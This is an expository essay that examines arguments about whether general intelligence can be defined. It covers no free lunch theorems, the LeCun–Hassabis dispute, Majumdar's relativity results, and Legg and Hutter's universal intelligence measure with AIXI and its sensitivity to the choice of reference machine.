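Real problems are far from uniform, as pictures illustrate. If a computer chose each dot of a black-and-white picture by flipping a coin, every possible picture would be equally likely, but a person could watch such pictures for a lifetime and see only static. Photographs have edges, shadows and large areas of a single shade, so a program can often predict one part from another, which is why they compress well, unlike static.

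Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the same is true of data in general. Nearly all datasets in a uniform sample have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that no program much shorter than the data can produce them. Data from real problems is much more often simple in this sense. Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks have a similar bias toward simplicity. Even untrained language models with randomly set parameters tend to produce low-complexity sequences, and networks designed for computer vision could compress data from seemingly unrelated fields.

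The result about vision networks is the most relevant to AGI, because a system can compress data only if it has found some regularity in it. If each field had its own kind of pattern, a network designed for images should be useless in other fields. Its success at compressing their data suggests that different fields share a good deal of structure, although compressing a field's data is a much smaller achievement than competence in that field.

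For search, Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives an exact condition for when the theorem applies. All algorithms perform equally well on average over a finite set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", meaning that shuffling any function's values among the points always gives another function in the set. For example, if each string lists a function's values at three points, the set 001, 010 and 100 is closed because shuffling a single 1 among three places only gives the other two strings. The set 000, 001, 011 and 111, in which the values never fall from left to right, is not closed because shuffling 001 can give 010. Practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. Two pumps with nearly the same dimensions usually have similar running costs, for example, and shuffling the costs at random would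 destroy that pattern.

A no free lunch result can hold for search without holding for prediction. Igel and Toussaint also extend the condition to functions with unequal probabilities. In the example where constant functions are common, the probability of a function depends only on how many 1s it has, so shuffling its values doesn't change that probability. No order of searching the three points therefore beats another, but a learner can predict the third label better than chance.

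However, Wolpert and Macready point out that structure in the world helps only an algorithm that reflects it, and a similar theorem holds if one averages over all the ways that problems could be distributed. Wolpert also argues that proofs in favor of simple explanations assume a world in which such explanations tend to succeed. That is logically correct, but everyone makes an assumption of this sort. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same set of prediction methods. One picks the method with the best record on data it hasn't seen, and the other picks the one with the worst. Averaged over all possible functions, the second scientist does just as well as the first. No real scientist, including those who cite the theorem against AGI, would work like the second.

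Ebtekar and colleagues give a speculative account of how a useful bias toward simple patterns could arise in living things without being learned. In their toy version of evolution, each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If the first generation contained every possible function in equal numbers, the creatures that survived three days would do no better than chance on the fourth. In nature, however, molecules form simple computing devices more easily than complicated ones, so simple functions would be more common from the start and evolution could build on them. Legg and Hutter's formula has a similar preference for simplicity built in.

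### Whether limited resources favor specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality requires too much energy. A system with a finite amount of energy can use it on a few tasks or spread it over many, and if there are infinitely many tasks, the share for each one approaches zero. They present this as a restatement of the no free lunch theorem, but it is a separate argument, because the theorem does not involve energy and would hold even if energy were unlimited.

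Effort spent on one task often helps with others, contrary to what the argument about energy assumes. Learning to read, for example, prepares someone to study both law and medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training a system on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but they also point to "negative transfer", in which training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the two share limited capacity. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks and the size of the network, so researchers have to measure it rather than deduce it from a theorem.

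Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that planning is hard because, in the worst case, many planning problems become unmanageable as they grow. The standard example, which LeCun uses in *Learning Abstractions*, is the traveling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are 181,440 routes through 10 cities and about 61 quadrillion through 20. They conclude that an agent does better by restricting the problems it takes on, so that it can exploit their particular structure.

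But the worst cases are as hard for a specialist as for anyone else. Route-planning programs can find excellent routes through thousands of cities because researchers have spent decades fitting their methods to the maps people care about. A general system could learn those methods too, or run the programs.

Their main practical example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which succeeded by concentrating on that one task. They think an AI that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to match a protein specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for instance by sending different tasks to different parts of itself. They concede a lot with this exception, because most definitions of AGI concern what a system can do and allow it to be built from specialized parts, much as a general hospital relies on specialists to treat almost any condition.

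With the same resources, a specialized system probably outperforms a general one in many cases, which is a good reason to expect specialized systems to remain useful. But this is little evidence against the possibility of AGI, since a general system might have far more resources and would not have to be the best at anything. A machine could be worse than AlphaFold at predicting protein structures and still be better than people at nearly everything people do.

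### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued about this in public. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as how well an agent does across all computable environments. Hassabis described a weaker property, the ability to learn any computable task given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that the no free lunch theorem means any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kinds of problems it learns from. But he said that human brains and today's large AI models are extremely general because they are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealized computer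 with unlimited memory, and the most versatile kind can carry out any computation any other computer can.

They also disagreed about what chess shows. LeCun said people are terrible at it because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis found it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, along with science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues later replied in support of LeCun. They doubt that brains are approximate Turing machines, but argue that even if brains were, real limits would still leave people with only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

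That is a fair reply to the point about Turing machines. A home computer from the 1980s would also be universal in this sense if it had unlimited memory, but nobody would call it generally intelligent. A system that can run any program can't necessarily learn any task. Someone has to write the program, or the system has to work it out from examples, which requires a suitable bias. "Enough data" could remove this difficulty, but if that means data containing every answer, the system only has to memorize them.

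However, every possible system can handle only a tiny share of all functions. Consider functions that take ten yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no output. A complete table of answers for such a function has 1,024 entries, so there are 2^1,024 functions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Short programs are so much scarcer than functions that fewer than one function in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than its table. Nearly all of the functions therefore have almost no pattern to learn, and the only way to get the answers right is to store the table. This applies to a planet-sized computer as much as to a person. The share of all functions that a system can handle therefore can't distinguish narrow systems from broad ones, and it is a poor measure of what people lack.

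LeCun's side shows that people are far from the limit of what is possible, and that a system able to learn anything in principle may learn much less in practice. Hassabis shows that a brain with a narrow history can still take up work that nothing in that history prepared it for. I think Hassabis's point is closer to what most people mean by "general". They disagree less than their language suggests, since Hassabis accepts some specialization and LeCun expects machines to match people in every domain. Neither says how wide a range of tasks a system must handle to count as general.

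### AGI relative to a distribution of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, tries to show mathematically that nothing is an AGI in itself. The paper defines an AGI relative to a family of tasks, a probability for each task, a way of scoring performance and a budget of resources. An agent must also meet nine conditions, including breadth, transfer from old tasks to new ones, and robustness. Breadth means having a probability of at least 1 − δ of passing a randomly drawn task, where δ is the failure rate the definition allows.

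Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof uses one distribution that contains only a task the agent does well and another that contains only a task it does badly, with the passing scores set between its two levels of performance. The proof is valid, but it treats a single task as a test of general intelligence, which no ordinary definition of AGI does. It doesn't show whether the result would hold for two distributions that both contained a wide range of tasks.

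The second theorem concerns small changes in the distribution. Majumdar describes them as "arbitrarily small", but the proof needs a change larger than the allowed failure rate. Suppose the definition allows failure on 5 percent of tasks. An agent that never fails under the original distribution stops qualifying only if more than 5 percent of the probability moves to tasks it can't do. An agent that fails 4 percent of the time can stop qualifying after a shift of just over 1 percentage point. So only systems that barely qualify are vulnerable to small changes, as with any pass mark.

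Another theorem is that an agent's lowest average score, over all possible distributions of tasks, equals its score on its worst task, because one possible distribution contains only that task. A guarantee for every distribution therefore requires the agent to pass every task in the family. That is demanding, but it is impossible only if some task in the family is impossible. Comparing systems is easier, since a system that dominates another has a higher average score under every distribution, just as it does under any weighting.

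Majumdar's theorem that universal robustness is impossible has a faulty proof. The last step requires 1 to be no greater than 1 − δ, which is true only when δ is zero, so the argument works only against a standard that allows no failures.

The paper's most striking claim is that no program can certify AGI. It relies on Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no program can examine the code of every other program and always decide correctly whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or all lack it. The same obstacle applies to simpler questions, such as whether a program ever prints the letter "a". Programmers can still answer that question for many individual programs, and they can test the others. Rice's theorem also probably does not apply here, because Majumdar gives every agent a limited budget. If the budget and the set of tasks are both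 finite, one could in principle run the agent on every task and count the failures.

Majumdar concludes that predictions of when AGI will arrive have no formal meaning unless they specify the tasks and the method of scoring. This is right and supports the weak version of the critics' argument, but it is a reason to write more careful predictions. For example, a prediction that names a thousand kinds of work, a passing score for each and a year can turn out to be wrong.

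## Universal intelligence: a score over all computable environments

A definition that ranks agents must specify which tasks count, how to score them and how much weight each one gets. Legg and Hutter's formula does this without referring to people. It includes every environment that a computer could simulate, scores an agent in each by the total reward it can expect there, and gives more weight to simpler environments. The weighted total is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

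### The agent and the environment as rules

In the formal version of their scheme, the environment and the agent take turns. The environment begins by sending an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and the exchange continues, producing a history:

*o*₁ *r*₁ *a*₁ *o*₂ *r*₂ *a*₂ *o*₃ *r*₃ *a*₃ …

Each *o* is an observation, each *r* is a reward between 0 and 1, and each *a* is an action from a finite list.

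The agent, written π, is a rule that takes the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. In the coin game, a player who always guesses "one" follows a rule that gives that guess a probability of 1 whatever has happened. A player who counts the heads follows a more complicated rule, whose guesses depend on the history.

The environment, written μ, is also a rule that takes the history and gives a probability for each possible next observation and reward. If the coins are fair, guessing "one" earns the reward half the time, and guessing "zero" or "two" earns it a quarter of the time.

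### One number for each environment

The next step is to turn a stream of rewards into a single number. This is hard because which of two agents did better can depend on how much later rewards are worth. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 every round. Another averages 0.2 a round while it explores for 80 rounds, then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36, but the second draws level at round 640 and leads from then on.

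The usual solution is to multiply each reward by a fixed factor below 1 for every round of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it is 10 rounds away and about 0.004 if it is 100 rounds away. An agent judged this way has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Other factors give other limits, but for every limit some task needs more foresight, just as looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

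Legg and Hutter wanted a definition that did not depend on a setting like this, so they required the total reward from any environment to be at most 1. An agent's score in an environment, V(π, μ), is then its expected total reward, which is always between 0 and 1.

The original coin game breaks this rule because it pays $1 for every correct guess, forever. It would qualify if the prize were 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. A player who always guessed "one" would then expect a total of 1/2. Early rewards matter more than late ones in this version, but other environments give rewards slowly or only at the end. Under the cap, each environment therefore determines how much early and late rewards count, and the formula includes every pattern of rewards that a computer could produce.

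### Which environments count

Legg and Hutter wanted the range of environments to be as wide as possible, but they included only those whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Some conceivable environments have no finite description, so nobody could ever run a test in them, and most would have hardly any pattern for an agent to learn. Computable environments can still involve chance. For example, a short program can assign heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each, even though no program can predict how a fair coin will land.

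This restriction is fairly mild. No known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, and an ordinary computer with enough time could compute anything a quantum computer can. Even if someone discovered an uncomputable process, computable environments would probably still approximate most situations very well.

### Why simple environments count for more

Computable environments can't all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity.

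Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 next. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for *k* = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for *k* = 5. IQ tests count 10 as correct, so they implicitly test whether people use Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment μ. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. If the shortest program is 5 bits long, the weight is 1/32, which is also the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. No program may be the beginning of another, which ensures that the weights add up to no more than 1. The lengths depend on the programming language, or "reference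 machine".

The weights are meant to favor agents that reason well over agents that get lucky. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, asks "Yes or no?" about each, and hands over the note only if the player says yes. By the 13th note, a sensible player says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the 13th. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The sensible player made the better choice but had the worse result, so a single environment is a poor guide to intelligence. On average over many environments, with simple ones weighted more, following the obvious pattern works better.

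*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments, but describes the use of Occam's razor as "a particular type of Bayesian thinking". The weights are thus a substantive choice, which someone could accept or reject separately from the rest of the definition.

### Complexity and difficulty

The weights depend on how complex an environment is, which is different from how difficult it is. An environment full of intricate relationships could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so that even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score. A simple environment can also be extremely hard. For example, it could contain an opponent that plays perfect chess by searching through every possible game, because the program for that opponent could be quite short, though it would take an impractically long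 time to run.

Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. They don't weight environments by difficulty, because they want to test whether an agent uses Occam's razor, which applies to explanations of the world. An agent in a new environment doesn't know what a good solution would look like. It has to guess what kind of environment it is in, and by Occam's razor it should consider simpler ones more likely.

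### The formula

Universal intelligence is the sum, over all the allowed environments, of each environment's weight times the agent's score in it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Υ is the Greek capital letter upsilon. A toy example with three environments, whose complexities are 2, 5 and 20 bits, shows how the sum works for two agents. One is a specialist that is perfect in the third environment and useless in the others. The other is a simple learner that does fairly well in the first two and fails in the third.

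| Complexity | Weight | Specialist's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20 bits | about 0.00000095 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | about 0.000001 | about 0.169 |

The learner's total is about 177,000 times the specialist's. To catch up, the specialist would have to master roughly 177,000 environments of 20 bits each, which would make it far less specialized.

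However, an agent that was perfect in the 2-bit environment and useless in the other two would score 0.25 and beat the learner. The formula heavily penalizes agents that are good only at something complicated, but penalizes narrowness itself much less. In the full sum, no single environment has all the weight, so an agent needs breadth to get close to the top score, but it could still get a middling score by doing well in a few very simple environments.

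### Ranking simple agents

Legg and Hutter check that the formula ranks several agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks last, apart from agents that try to do badly. It earns some reward because some environments give it regardless of the agent's actions, but it can't exploit any pattern.

Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue fails at even trivial tasks in others. It ranks below a "basic" learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, takes that action 90 percent of the time, and otherwise acts at random.

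The basic learner misses some very simple patterns. In one environment, the agent can go up or down and earns a reward only when its action differs from its previous one. The basic learner can't learn to alternate because it doesn't record its last action, but a learner that takes account of the last two rounds can.

Another environment has a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round *k* earns a reward of 2^(−*k*−4). Climbing earns nothing, but the agent slides down in the next round, and sliding in round *k* earns 2^(−*k*). Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting twice. An agent that considers only its next reward usually stays at the bottom, while one that looks two rounds ahead climbs. Legg and Hutter therefore rank the agent that looks ahead above the one with only a longer memory, which ranks above the basic learner.

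The order is plausible, but the argument for it is loose. The argument is that an agent with more memory can adapt to any pattern the basic learner can. However, the agent with more memory may take longer to adapt, because it has to keep statistics on more situations and has fewer examples of each. The basic learner could therefore score higher in environments that give most of their reward early.

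No agent dominates another across all computable environments, meaning that it does at least as well in every one and better in some. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves this with a simple construction. If two agents would at some point act differently in the same situation, a computable environment can lead them both there and then, based on their actions, give one the maximum reward forever and the other nothing. A second environment can do the opposite. Even ranking people above thermostats therefore requires weighting the environments, and dominance can settle a comparison only over a narrower set of tasks.

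### AIXI and the top of the scale

AIXI, the theoretical agent mentioned earlier, has the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, with a probability based on the weight used in the score, 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the probability of the others. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward.

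AIXI needs no separate instruction to explore. If trying something new is likely to reveal a better source of reward, the expected total reward already includes that benefit. AIXI stops exploring once its uncertainty about the environment is too low for exploration to increase that total.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter helped to write, explains that AIXI is "optimal" in the sense that it gets the highest average reward across all environments, weighted as in the formula. Another agent can do better in a particular environment, for instance because someone built it for that environment.

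No computer can run AIXI. To find the Kolmogorov complexity of an environment, a program would have to confirm that no shorter program describes the same environment, but no general method can tell which of the shorter programs will never produce an answer. Even if all the complexities were known, working through every possible future would take far too long.

Even AIXI isn't good at every computable task. One computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does, and another always gives the maximum. Leike and Hutter point out that every agent's score is therefore strictly between 0 and 1. Like the similar objection from Goldfeder and colleagues, this doesn't stop the formula from ranking agents that fall short of the top score by different amounts.

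In 2007 Legg and Hutter thought it conceivable that a more general no free lunch theorem might limit the intelligence of computable agents. Leike and Hutter later showed that computable agents can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score, in a version of the measure that discounts later rewards. Such an agent needs only a table listing what AIXI would do in every possible history up to some round, after which the remaining rewards are too small to matter. The table is finite, so a computer could use it, but it would be enormous and nobody knows how to fill it in. Being computable therefore does not by itself keep an agent's score far below AIXI's, but this leaves open how close a machine with a realistic amount of memory could come.

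### Estimating a score that nobody can compute

Critics also object that nobody can compute the score. Legg and Hutter accept this and suggest approximations, for example replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run, so that the perfect chess opponent would no longer count as simple. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure in his C-test, which asks people or programs to continue sequences of letters. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12, and the answer is g. The C-test only involves prediction, so it can't show whether an agent can explore or plan.

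Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to estimate the full score. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight commands, and used each program as an environment. Random sampling produces short programs more often than long ones, so it favors simple environments without anyone having to calculate their complexity.

Several adjustments made the test practical. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, never read the agent's actions, or never produced output. They added a command that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. Rewards ran from −100 to +100, and a random bit decided whether to reverse their sign, so an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

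Legg and Veness tested six agents, mostly on samples of 10,000 programs. When each trial lasted 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores its observations. Next came three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each situation. MC-AIXI, which approximates AIXI by learning a limited model of its environment and simulating possible futures, scored highest. Its score consistently rose when it simulated more futures before each action.

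In shorter trials, MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The other agents kept their order. This result supports the doubt about Legg and Hutter's informal ranking, since a more powerful learner can do worse when it has little time to learn.

In the experiment, a sampled version of the measure produced a sensible and fairly stable ranking of simple learning programs. Changing the number of symbols or the time limit made little difference. But Legg and Veness tried only one programming language, and they discarded slow programs, which left out environments that the original formula includes. They also acknowledge that no experiment can show that a definition of intelligence is correct.

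### Ranking, generality and the human range

In principle, the formula ranks any two agents, because each has a definite score. It also applies to agents far more capable than humans, because it doesn't depend on how well people perform. On these two points, it answers the objection that "more intelligent" must mean "more like us".

No particular value of Υ marks the point at which a system counts as general, and the toy example shows that breadth and score are different things. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum with no exact threshold for AGI, and say their use of the score is "not literal". They define AGI informally, as a system at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Legg and Hutter are among those colleagues, and the definition they published nearly 20 years earlier avoids any reference to people.

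Nobody knows where people would fall on the scale either. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialized for processing information from the senses. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning programs. Legg and Veness mention experiments with a related test in which people did no better than a simple Q-learning program. That test used small environments with random structure, which probably suited the program better than the people.

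A result like that would be a problem for using the formula to define superintelligence. Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed people in the domains they care about. Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, so if people score about the same as it does, a system could score far above people without meeting that requirement.

The weights help explain how this could happen. A program describing an office, with its staff, language and paperwork, would probably be extremely long, so the office would have almost no weight in the score. The formula mainly measures how well an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment from scratch. A language model doesn't start from scratch, because it has already trained on a large part of the internet. Genewein and colleagues say a fair comparison would first give AIXI the same training data.

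They also consider limiting the environments to tasks that interest humans now or will in the future. That would bring the score closer to what people mean by AGI and superintelligence. But someone would have to decide which tasks are interesting, as the critics argue, and AIXI would lose many of its guarantees.

### The cost of thinking

Several definitions on Legg and Hutter's list require an intelligent agent to make good use of limited time and resources, but their formula has no such requirement. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that needed a million years per move would get the same score as one that answered at once. An agent that was just a huge table of prepared answers could also score very well.

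Legg and Hutter defend leaving resource limits out of the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they say, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. They also argue that the definition need not mention resource limits if every real agent has them. They agree that efficiency matters, but treat it as a separate quantity. The formula does reflect one kind of efficiency, because an agent that learns from fewer observations starts collecting rewards sooner.

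The rat example is convincing about size but less so about speed. Someone who took a year to answer each question in a conversation would not seem very intelligent, however good the answers were. For real machines, the simplest remedy is to treat a program, its computer and a time limit together as the agent. MC-AIXI allowed to run many simulations is then a different agent from MC-AIXI allowed only a few, and it has a higher score.

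*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes this approach by making measured intelligence depend on both an algorithm and the hardware that runs it. The paper also replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. That makes the score easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and their weights.

### Goals as rewards

The formula counts an agent as successful only when it collects reward, and not every agent wants the reward. A person who didn't care about the points in a game would score as badly as one who couldn't work out how to earn them. Animal researchers have a similar problem, because a rat that fails a test may not have understood the task. Legg and Hutter accept that results based on rewards need careful interpretation.

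Legg and Hutter also admit that placing rewards in the environment is artificial. In reality, rewards don't come from the environment. When a person touches something hot, the pain comes from inside the person. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum, as a person might by taking drugs. They say a more accurate scheme would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent. They put this system inside the environment to keep the formula simple.

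Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that AIXI models only agents that maximize an external reward. It extends AIXI to a much wider class of goals by assigning a utility to each possible history as a whole. An agent could then care about the pattern of events in its history even if no reward signal measured it.

This extension raises the question of what happens when a history stops, because some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers make predictions only up to a certain point. One interpretation is that the agent might die there. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky action gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 percent chance of killing the agent before the reward arrives. If the first round has a weight of 1/2 and each later round has half the weight of the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always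 taking the risk is worth 2/3, assuming that death is worth zero. If all the agent's rewards were negative, the same assumption would make death attractive, so a more general agent needs an explicit utility for histories that end early. The other interpretation is that the agent doesn't know what comes next, and Wyeth and Hutter develop a way to make decisions under that kind of ignorance.

Their work answers the objection for AIXI, since an ideal agent need not pursue external rewards, but it doesn't provide a new intelligence score. Testing an agent that has its own goals would require finding out what those goals are. The original formula avoids that problem because it specifies the goals.

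### An agent outside its world

AIXI also treats itself as separate from the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes a common comparison with someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but is not part of the game. Real agents are part of their environments. A robot can run out of power, and a person can drink too much and make worse decisions.

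The intelligence score has the same limitation, because π is a fixed rule that nothing in the environment can change. An environment can stop rewarding the agent, but it can't damage the agent's memory or give it a faster processor. The score therefore doesn't measure an agent's ability to protect its hardware or improve its own program, although both abilities matter in arguments about superintelligence.

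AIXI also has a problem with worlds that contain another AIXI. Such a world is not computable, and AIXI considers only computable environments, so it would never consider the true one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) points out this problem and proposes a version for several agents in which each can reason about a world that includes the others.

The most obvious repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can fail even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule. But those sequences are uncomputable, and the proof assumes an adversary picks them. Nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose such actions. A standard adjustment to the probabilities also lets the agent learn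 any environment that doesn't involve chance, provided the exchange never ends.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that researchers at MIRI developed using "reflective oracles". These are imaginary devices that answer questions about what other machines will do, including machines that consult the same device. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI can belong to the class of things it reasons about, and a procedure can approximate this version more closely the longer it runs. But this version still assumes unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat an opportunity to improve itself.

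## Whether the score depends on an arbitrary choice

Universal intelligence doesn't require a list of human tasks, but someone still has to choose the reference machine, the computer or programming language that determines how long each environment's program is. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe in one language might take 12 in another, which would change its weight in the score. If this choice can change which of two agents scores higher, the score is still relative, as critics complain, but to the choice of machine instead of the choice of tasks.

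### The invariance theorem

Legg and Hutter's defense relies on a standard result called the invariance theorem. A universal machine can imitate any other machine if it has a suitable translation program. Suppose machine A can imitate machine B using a translator *c* bits long. Whatever B produces from some program, A can produce by running the translator followed by the same program. So for every object *x*,

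K_A(*x*) ≤ K_B(*x*) + *c*.

The constant *c* depends on the two machines but not on *x*, and a translator in the other direction gives a similar limit. Legg and Hutter expect the constant to be small for reasonable machines.

The choice of machine hardly matters for long strings. If one machine needs 1,000,000 bits to describe a string and another needs 1,000,300, the difference is negligible. The choice also has a limited effect on prediction. AIXI predicts using a method called Solomonoff induction. If a computer program generates a sequence without using chance, the number of mistakes this method makes is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching machines raises that limit by at most a fixed amount, however long the sequence is.

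The intelligence score is more sensitive because it uses the lengths as exponents. An environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so a change of *c* bits multiplies or divides it by 2^*c*. Ten bits change the weight by a factor of 1,024, and 100 bits by about 10^30. Hibbard points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that a finite number of environments determine all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that a different reference machine could change how agents compare.

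### Reversing a ranking

In the earlier toy example, a simple learner scored about 177,000 times as much as a specialist. Choosing a different machine can reverse their order. On the new machine, the one-digit program "1" runs the specialist's environment. If a program begins with "00", the machine ignores those two digits and runs the rest as the old machine would. The new machine is therefore still universal, since it can do everything the old one could with programs two digits longer.

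| Old length | New length | New weight | Specialist's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 bits | 7 bits | about 0.0078 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 20 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | about 0.042 |

The specialist now leads by almost 12 to 1, although both agents behave as before. The invariance theorem still holds, because no length has changed by more than 19 bits.

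Hibbard proves that the same trick works for any environment. His machine runs a chosen environment μ from the program "1" and requires a long row of zeros before the program for any other. Every agent π then has a score of

V(π, μ)/2 ≤ Υ(π) < V(π, μ)/2 + ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes. With 11 zeros, all the other environments together add less than 0.001. If μ is chess, the "universal" score is little more than half of an agent's score at chess, and Deep Blue beats the simple learners that Legg and Hutter ranked above it.

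This problem is more serious because no agent dominates another, as Leike and Hutter proved. If two agents would act differently in at least one situation, Hibbard's machine can give half the weight to an environment that favors either one. So no ranking of two such agents holds on every universal machine, and a thermostat scores higher than a person on at least one.

### How misleading a machine can be

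Leike and Hutter studied how badly the choice of machine could distort the score. Their results are notable partly because Hutter helped invent the formula.

One of their machines gives every agent the same score, so a brilliant agent does no better than a random one. Suppose an agent has two possible actions and only its first *m* rounds count. The first *m* digits of each program, one per round, determine which action is sent to the environment. A 0 sends the agent's action, and a 1 sends the other action instead. Every sequence of *m* digits has the same weight, so the environment is equally likely to receive either action, whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural because even its shortest program is longer than *m* bits. The result also fails if the agent's lifetime increases and the machine stays the same.

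Their other machine can be built around any computable rule of behavior, such as "do nothing". It gives a large weight to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows the rule. If the agent breaks the rule, it gets no reward from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to "hell".

Suppose this environment has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. An agent that follows the rule sees the same things whether or not the threat is real, so its experience never changes those odds. Breaking the rule brings reward only if the threat is false, which has a probability of 1/101, so the expected reward is less than 1 percent of the maximum. AIXI based on this machine therefore keeps following the rule as long as doing so would normally earn more than 1 percent of the maximum.

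For example, the task might be to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, and the rule might get only every third digit right. AIXI would follow the rule and do worse than someone flipping a coin. It would predict well if it maximized only its next reward, because later punishment would then not affect its choices.

It follows that an AIXI based on a badly chosen machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original machine. The same can happen if AIXI is kept fixed and the measure is changed to give almost all the weight to an environment that forever punishes AIXI's first action and rewards any other. AIXI then scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. For any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible.

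Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a "relative theory", though they think AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI. More recently, Genewein and colleagues wrote that AIXI will eventually outperform more specialized algorithms as a set of tests broadens toward the full range the score covers. Leike and Hutter's results show that this isn't guaranteed if AIXI and the tests use different machines.

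AIXI can't always learn enough to recover from a bad start, because later rewards count for less and so it has to collect rewards before it has explored enough. Leike and Hutter describe a modified agent, BayesExp, that explores more and eventually does well on average whichever machine it uses. But it has to take actions that it predicts will very likely be extremely harmful or dangerous.

"Entirely subjective" slightly overstates what Leike and Hutter proved. They showed that some machines give absurd scores, but not whether scores differ much between the machines people would actually choose. Legg and Hutter thought that natural choices of machine made little difference to how their simple agents ranked, but they did not test this, and Legg and Veness's later experiment used only one programming language.

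### Whether simple environments deserve more weight

Some critics object to favoring simple environments at all, whichever machine is used to measure simplicity. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. They say that "simplicity" is vague, that people interpret it very differently, and that they know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely. They argue that scientists find simplicity and complexity together, as when elementary particles combine into galaxies.

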